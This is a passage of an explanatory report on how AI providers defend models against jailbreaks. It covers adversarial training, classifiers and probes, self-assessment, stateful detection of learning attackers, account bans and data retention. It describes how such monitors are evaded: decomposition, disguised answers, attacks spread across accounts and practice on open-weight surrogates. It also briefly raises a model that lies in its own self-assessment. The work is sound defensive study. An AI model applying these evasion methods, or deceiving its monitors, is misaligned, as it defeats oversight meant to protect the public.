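The main objection to adversarial training is that a model may learn to resist the attacker it trained against and still fail against a different one. For example, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 extensively to put trusted instructions first, yet fake chain-of-thought attacks, which were new, almost always worked on it. GPT-5.6 resists these attacks, but only after OpenAI had discovered them and trained against GPT-Red.

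OpenAI tested how far GPT-5.6's resistance extends beyond its training. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back some datasets and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works on software with many tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test and 89% in the best case. Training therefore helped with attacks and tasks that were new to the model, although many of the strongest attacks still worked. Most of the tests used GPT-Red's attacks, so they are weaker evidence of how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker with a different style.

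The human attacks from the 2025 competition come from a different source, but they are a fairly easy test, since they succeeded on only 13% of scenarios even against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them after OpenAI corrected one grading mistake.

A harder test would be to train a new attacker directly against GPT-5.6. Shilov and colleagues did something close to this with GPT-5.6 Luna, and their attacker succeeded on 36% of its goals. That is far above GPT-Red's rates on GPT-5.6, but the tasks were different, and Luna is a different model from Sol, possibly with different training. Still, the result suggests that GPT-Red's low success rates don't apply to every learned attacker. Slingshot's success against a model hardened against hidden instructions suggests that training against one kind of attack may even make another easier.

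A defence can perform much better against old attacks than against an attacker that adapts. Anthropic used Anvil, an adaptive attacker, to improve classifiers meant to stop leaks of hidden reasoning. The share of a fixed set of replayed attacks that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil still got through, but the number of requests it needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. A provider looking only at the replayed attacks would think it had almost solved the problem, when a determined attacker could still succeed with three to three and a half times as many requests as before.

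That extra expense may still deter real attackers. Over the same period, the success rate of real-world attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 33.8% to 0% on Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. According to 智东西, Anthropic cautioned that it had improved other protections at the same time, so the drop can't be credited to Anvil alone. Sending thousands more requests also gives the provider more chances to notice an attacker.

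## Filters and monitors that judge each conversation

Adversarial training changes the target itself, so a prompt that still gets past the target's refusals has nothing else to overcome. Providers therefore add separate models that read the user's request, the target's answer or both, and can block the exchange or report it. The chance that a prompt gets a harmful answer through is then

P(target complies) × P(filters miss it | target complies).

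Suppose one prompt in 20 gets past the target, and the filters miss one in 20 of the resulting answers. Then only one prompt in 400 succeeds. If the attacker learns from groups of eight attempts with a yes-or-no reward, the filters reduce the share of groups containing a success from about 34% to about 2%.

The benefit depends on the filters making different mistakes from the target. A trick that gets the target to comply may not work on a filter, because developers train the filter only to classify text as allowed or forbidden. But if the same way of disguising harm works on both, the filters will miss far more than one answer in 20.

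### One request through the layers

Suppose a user sends a disguised request for help with a chemical weapon to a model with several layers of protection:

1. **Input check.** A classifier reads the request. If it recognises the purpose, the service refuses or passes the request to a weaker model.
2. **Answer.** If the classifier misses it, the target may still refuse because of its safety training.
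3. **Output check.** If the target starts to answer, a classifier reads the text as it appears and can cut it off.
4. **Later review.** If the whole answer gets through, another check can still mark the conversation for a person to read.

Each layer has more information than the one before. The input check has only the request, while the reviewer has the whole conversation and more time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each checking for a particular kind of harm. Most are versions of Claude that the company has fine-tuned or given written instructions.

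### How written rules become a filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company built an early set of these filters. Its staff first wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. They then used Claude to write many requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and varied these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, adding harmless questions from a contractor to reduce mistaken blocks. When a new attack appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

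Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power.

An updated version addressed both problems. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% for Claude alone to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

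In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least one question had spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on the challenge.

The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weakness.

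### Reading the answer together with the question

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a request in pieces that looked harmless, or get the target model to word its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. They therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

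To save money, a cheaper classifier screened all the traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the expensive one. The first classifier could flag conversations more readily because a false alarm led only to a second check, not a refusal.

The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the target's own internal activity. At each token t, the numbers the target has already computed form a long list ψ<sub>t</sub>. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up, and turns the total into a probability of harm:

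z<sub>t</sub> = w · ψ<sub>t</sub> + b, p<sub>t</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z<sub>t</sub></sup>).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter open model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to rate an opening shared by harmful and harmless answers as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe gave harm the highest probability. They also averaged z over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not stop a harmless answer.

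When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too. The system then decides on the combined score

0.55 z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 z<sub>classifier</sub>.

The probe and the classifier together did better on recorded jailbreak attempts than either did alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so its mistakes were probably more independent. Schwinn and colleagues compared automated judges with people and found that panels of judges often lack this independence.

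The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
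| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Its refusal rate was 0.05% over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but Anthropic had reported 0.38% as an increase in refusals, measured on a small sample. The table gives a fairer comparison, which shows a modest improvement over the older design.

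The evidence that the final design is harder to break is also weaker than the table suggests. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the reward scheme for red-teamers changed. The evidence that cost fell is much stronger.

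Expert red-teamers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anvil has since outperformed human testers against Anthropic's classifiers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A disguise that gets past the filters can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, it got 32.3% and 49% right. *The Jailbreak Tax* measures this kind of loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy, which gives losses of about 56% and 34%. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that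 reduces accuracy less.

### The classifiers around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model to copy its abilities). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the service sends these requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A harmless user who triggers a classifier can therefore still get an answer, and an attacker gets at most what Opus 4.8 can provide. Anthropic reported that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity tests.

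The weaker model still needs its own protection, because some of the attacks seeking exploits in the HackAgent study succeeded against it. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the later Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

The cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish four kinds of use, which Anthropic defined in July 2026:

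| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit during an authorised security test | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

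The second category is difficult because a professional tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and the text usually doesn't include who is asking or with whose permission. Finding flaws is also hard to separate from fixing them, as the dispute over "fix this code" showed.

Anthropic handles the uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. A classifier scores each request, and the provider blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic set the threshold low enough that the classifiers would block some requests it knew were probably benign, and made the margin much larger than for earlier models.

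Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1 but more restrictions, and it scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the loss to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the fallback occurred in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That could still be many sessions, though some would have involved harmful requests. Anthropic later narrowed one of the filters, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a classifier that triggers on far fewer benign requests than it did at launch.

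A filter protects only the subjects and traffic it covers. The cybersecurity classifiers, for instance, don't cover fraud. In the HackAgent study, the Fable models withstood every attack seeking exploits but not those seeking some other kinds of harm, so strong protection in one area is little evidence of protection in others. Traffic can also go unfiltered for administrative reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which even a perfect classifier would not have closed.

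Providers must also decide whether to tell users that a filter has acted. Anthropic initially hid the workings of one Fable 5 safeguard, then apologised and made the fallback visible. In a statement that Willison quoted in June 2026, Anthropic said that visible safeguards must be robust because people can probe them. Hidden ones, it said, can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. But users who don't know that a filter has acted can't tell why the answer got worse, or complain about a mistake.

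### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

A separate classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards and may not understand everything in the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a different kind of check at Anthropic. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction that tells Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

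This takes little extra computation because the system still has the results of processing the conversation in memory, so it only has to process the new instruction and generate a few more tokens. On real traffic, this added less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

Anthropic trained Claude in two stages to judge conversations for harm. Claude first learned to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had studied the full safety rules. This stage trained Claude to produce only the assessments, so it did not learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for using the right format, flagging the right conversations, classifying the harm correctly and giving priorities close to the stronger model's.

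On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed.

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but most conversations are harmless. Among a million harmless conversations, it produces

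1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 false flags.

Suppose there are also 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 780 of them. Only 780 of 10,780 flags, about 7%, are correct. At five minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about 900 hours to read them all. Reviewers therefore need the priority score to decide which flags to read first.

Larger models were much better at catching violations. In a test of four models, all with a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, according to 凤凰网. This supports the argument in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that detecting misuse is a capability, so stronger models should recognise subtler cases. Claude caught 80% to 90% of fraud after Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from its training data, so it had learned more than a list of known violations.

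O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the method gives up the main advantage of a second system, its independence. If a prompt has persuaded Claude to cooperate, the same model must then recognise that the conversation was harmful. A smaller, separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker's framing has not already worked on it. The good average results don't answer this objection, because an attack that deceives the model twice may be rare in ordinary traffic but common among skilled attackers. Self-assessment would also be a poor check on a model that deliberately deceives its users, since the model could lie in the assessment too.

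A test of self-assessment as a live filter partly supports the objection. 凤凰网 reports that the filter lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a visible block shows attackers which wording triggered it and they can keep changing the prompt until it passes. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background and gives users no sign of the result.

Self-assessment was introduced in June and, in that role, has found serious misuse that other methods missed. One customer's traffic contained more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

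### Blocking immediately or reviewing later

A live filter can tolerate far fewer false alarms than a background check. If it wrongly stopped 1% of harmless conversations, it would interrupt 10,000 users in a million. The final design by Cunningham and colleagues refused only about 500 ordinary requests in a million. A background check can operate at the 1% rate because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user. However, it flags a harmful answer only after the user has received it.

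Checking an answer as the target writes it lies between these extremes. The user hardly has to wait, but keeps whatever appeared before the filter stopped the answer. Holding back the whole answer until a classifier had read it would prevent this, but everyone would wait longer. Stopping partway could be enough for a dangerous recipe, since the last step may matter most, whereas a single damaging fact might get through in the first sentence.

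Computing cost no longer seems to be the main obstacle. The 2025 classifiers added nearly a quarter to the cost of running the model, whereas probes and self-assessment reuse computation the model has already done. Mistakenly blocked requests are harder to eliminate, especially in cybersecurity, where better classifiers can't recover information about the user that the request doesn't contain.

Later review also reduces privacy, because someone must keep the conversations. Forrester reported that Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days, which conflicts with the zero-retention arrangements some businesses want. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The system entered public beta in November, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands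 Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026), and is designed to find misuse spread over many requests that might each look harmless alone.

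## Detecting and slowing an attacker that is still learning

A filter that checks each conversation separately keeps no record of failed attempts, so an attacker can keep trying until one works. But those attempts are evidence of an attack, and training a prompt policy directly against a closed model produces a great many of them.

### What the provider would see

An attacker training a policy by the group-relative method might send eight versions of a request for each harmful goal at about the same time. The target refuses nearly all the early requests. After each update, the wording moves towards whatever scored best, and refusals become rarer. An honest user may reword a refused request two or three times, but is unlikely to do so for hundreds of harmful goals.

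| Activity | Requests to the closed model | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training a policy from scratch | 32,000 (Asawa and colleagues' estimate for an adviser) to 99,000 (RL-Hammer) | Many goals, batches of similar requests, refusals that become rarer |
| Adapting to one goal | 120 (Red-TTT) | One goal, wording that changes after each batch |
| Using a finished policy | Perhaps 1 to 10 per goal | Little repetition, but possibly a shared style |

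An attacker policy that has finished training is the hardest to notice, because it sends few requests and doesn't change in response to refusals. Its prompts may still resemble each other. RL-Hammer's attackers, for example, often use the same framing for every request.

An attacker can also hide a large number of requests by spreading them over many accounts. If 1,000 accounts split 32,000 calls evenly, each makes 32, which would look ordinary. The provider has to compare requests across accounts to see the pattern.

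### Linking requests that belong together

Researchers first tried detecting attackers from their queries with image classifiers. An attacker looking for a picture that fools a classifier sends many nearly identical ones, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for such sequences. *Blacklight* (2020) compared queries from all users, because an attacker can easily open new accounts. It cut the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). Attackers who adapted to such defences later broke them, as the title of *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) indicates.

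Text is harder to match than images, because an attacker can reword a request completely. Honest users also send similar requests all the time. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested the idea on filters for language models. Their system handles each request as follows:

1. A classifier judges the request on its own.
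2. Another model represents the request's meaning as a list of numbers, and the system adds it to the group of earlier requests closest in meaning, or starts a new group.
3. Once a group has five members, a language model reads a sample and decides whether together they look like an attack.
4. If they do, the system blocks every later request that falls into that group.

The researchers ran two automated attacks on 35 harmful goals from HarmBench. With only the ordinary classifier in place, Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past it on 77% of goals, using up to 250,000 queries per goal, and PAIR did so on 80%, using up to 9,600. Grouping cut these rates to 0% and 9%. Once the system has blocked a group, every further attempt in it fails, so the attacker can no longer tell a better prompt from a worse one.

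The system blocked 3.5% of ordinary requests, ten times the 0.35% blocked by the classifier alone. A provider could send suspicious groups to a reviewer instead of blocking them, but the attacker would keep learning in the meantime. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded on up to 100% of goals, and some could make the system block more honest users. Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose models as filters and didn't try to lower the false-alarm rate, so a provider's own system might do better.

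*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who split a hacking task among several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the paper's monitor caught 65.8% of these campaigns, compared with 55% for a monitor that read each conversation separately. Both refused 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The extra checks caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. But the improvement in detection shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and that share is far higher on a real service than in this test.

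Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for divided tasks, but found that it also helped against jailbreaks. Six testers attacked it for two months under 1,159 user IDs. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak when they switched accounts, and the monitor flagged requests more often as related attempts built up across sessions. An attacker model in training would probably also send many related attempts, although nobody appears to have tested this monitor against one.

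*Clio* (2024) also provides some evidence from real traffic. It describes an Anthropic tool that groups conversations by topic. The tool found a large group of conversations, from many accounts, that all used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play.

Detecting similar requests may not be enough to stop an attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers a service that can group related requests but can't tell which users are pooling their answers. If attackers can retry and see the results, even an ideal defender can't keep both attack success and wrongful refusals low. To protect itself effectively, the service must then either link accounts by some independent means or make it difficult to create new identities and retry repeatedly.

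### Making attempts and accounts expensive

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. With a cap of 1,000 a day, one account would need 32 days to make 32,000 calls, which gives the provider a month to notice. The cap does little against someone with thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign, attributed by the company to Alibaba, that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 850 per account, which is below the 1,000 cap, but at that rate the accounts together could have made 32,000 calls in about 15 minutes. The campaign's purpose was distillation, but the same accounts could have been used to train an attacker.

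No one appears to have published a measurement of how much rate limits alone slow a learning attacker. Rate limits do inconvenience honest customers, since a company that processes documents may send far more requests than an attacker who needs 120. Limiting only refused requests would affect fewer honest customers, but it would still obstruct researchers who study refusals, because their test sets are full of requests that a model should decline.

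An attacker whose account is banned still has the policy's weights and everything it has learned. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all the accounts together.

Bans work better when accounts are hard to replace. If the provider bans an account after n hostile requests on average, an attacker who needs N requests uses up

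N / n accounts.

With N = 32,000 and n = 50, the attacker needs 640 accounts, which would add $640 to the cost of training at $1 each, or $32,000 at $50 each. Better detection lowers n, and identity checks raise the price of each account. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resold access or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. These checks don't stop someone who takes over a legitimate customer's access. In another case from the same report, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks.

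Some of these measures also harm honest users. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but there appears to be no public figure for how many such bans are mistakes. Researchers are especially at risk because a jailbreak experiment produces the same traffic as an attack.

Providers can exempt people they have vetted. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes a manual process in which staff examine an organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and its information security. Approved users can then work without the live filters. An established laboratory can probably pass this check more easily than an independent researcher. Each exemption also creates another account that an attacker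 would have reason to steal.

### Telling the attacker less

An attacker can learn from failed attempts only if some score higher than others. If the service always returned the same short refusal, every failure would get the same score, even with a graded reward, and the policy would learn nothing until an attempt succeeded.

Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 suggests how much feedback can matter. On one of the eight questions, those who succeeded needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that giving government testers its classifiers' scores helped them refine their attacks. The testers also built a system that repeatedly improved a weak jailbreak until it became an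 effective universal one. Anthropic does not quantify how much the scores contributed.

An attacker can still learn when the provider hides the scores, because Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses only whether the filter blocked each request. An attacker who can read the answer can also see when a prompt has worked. In one distillation case, a lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that worked.

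Vague refusals make mistakes harder for honest users to correct, since they can't tell what caused the problem. Such refusals also make research less informative, as Fable 5's unexplained empty replies did in the HackAgent study.

### Repairing the filters

A provider can also change its filters while the attacker is still learning. In Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, other layers help staff find what the live classifiers miss:

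- Stronger classifiers, which don't have to keep up with live conversations, search for jailbreaks that got through.
- A bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks.
- Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

Once staff find a new jailbreak, they can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the live classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. For a policy trained with a yes-or-no reward on groups of eight attempts, the same drop would cut the share of groups containing a success from about 61% to 4%. But these were recorded attacks, and a live attacker would change its approach. Anvil, for example, kept getting past classifiers that stopped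 nearly all the recorded attacks.

Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days. Its false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions was also higher, up from 17.9% to 21.5%, so it would wrongly flag more of biologists' legitimate questions.

A developer can start fixing a jailbreak only after someone finds it. In May 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It thought it unlikely that an attacker would find one privately long before bounty hunters or others did. That judgement predates Anvil. A prompt policy may be harder to discover than a published jailbreak because its owner can keep it private and the policy writes a new prompt for each goal.

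The report also assumes that someone building such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give slower measures time to work. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help.

### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Linking requests over time requires storing them, which is why Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attack that sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and can be detected only when the requests are examined together. The company expected the rule to be unpopular and a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

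Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt to keep monitoring traffic without holding these records itself. Customers can keep them in their own cloud storage and use their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

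This arrangement suits a bank worried about a stolen key or a dishonest employee. It works less well if the customer itself is training an attacker, because the customer would receive the warnings about its own activity. Much therefore depends on which organisations Anthropic accepts. Separate storage may also make it harder to link the parts of an attack spread over several customers.

The system also has drawbacks for customers. They pay their cloud provider for storage, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* says they can't submit requests in large batches for later processing. While the system is being introduced, some eligible customers may use the Fable models with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says live classifiers still check their traffic, but these can't replace a record of past attempts.

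In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Axios reported that it would look for patterns across related conversations and send OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the text of those conversations. OpenAI would then learn of a suspicious customer directly, but would have less evidence to judge whether the warning was correct.

### Practice that the provider never sees

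An attacker that practices on an open-weight surrogate leaves the provider no early failures to link and no accounts to ban. Linking failures and banning accounts therefore work best when attacks transfer poorly from the surrogate to the closed model, as they did for RL-Hammer's attacker trained only against Llama 3.1 8B. If attacks transfer well, the provider has to rely on refusals, filters and later repairs.

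Attackers can also move to a less protected service. Anthropic reports that the Chinese lab Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

An attacker can combine both kinds of practice by training on an open model first and then adapting to the closed one. The Red-TTT experiments used 120 attempts per request. If an attacker spread that many attempts over several accounts, they would be easy to miss unless the provider compared them with each other.
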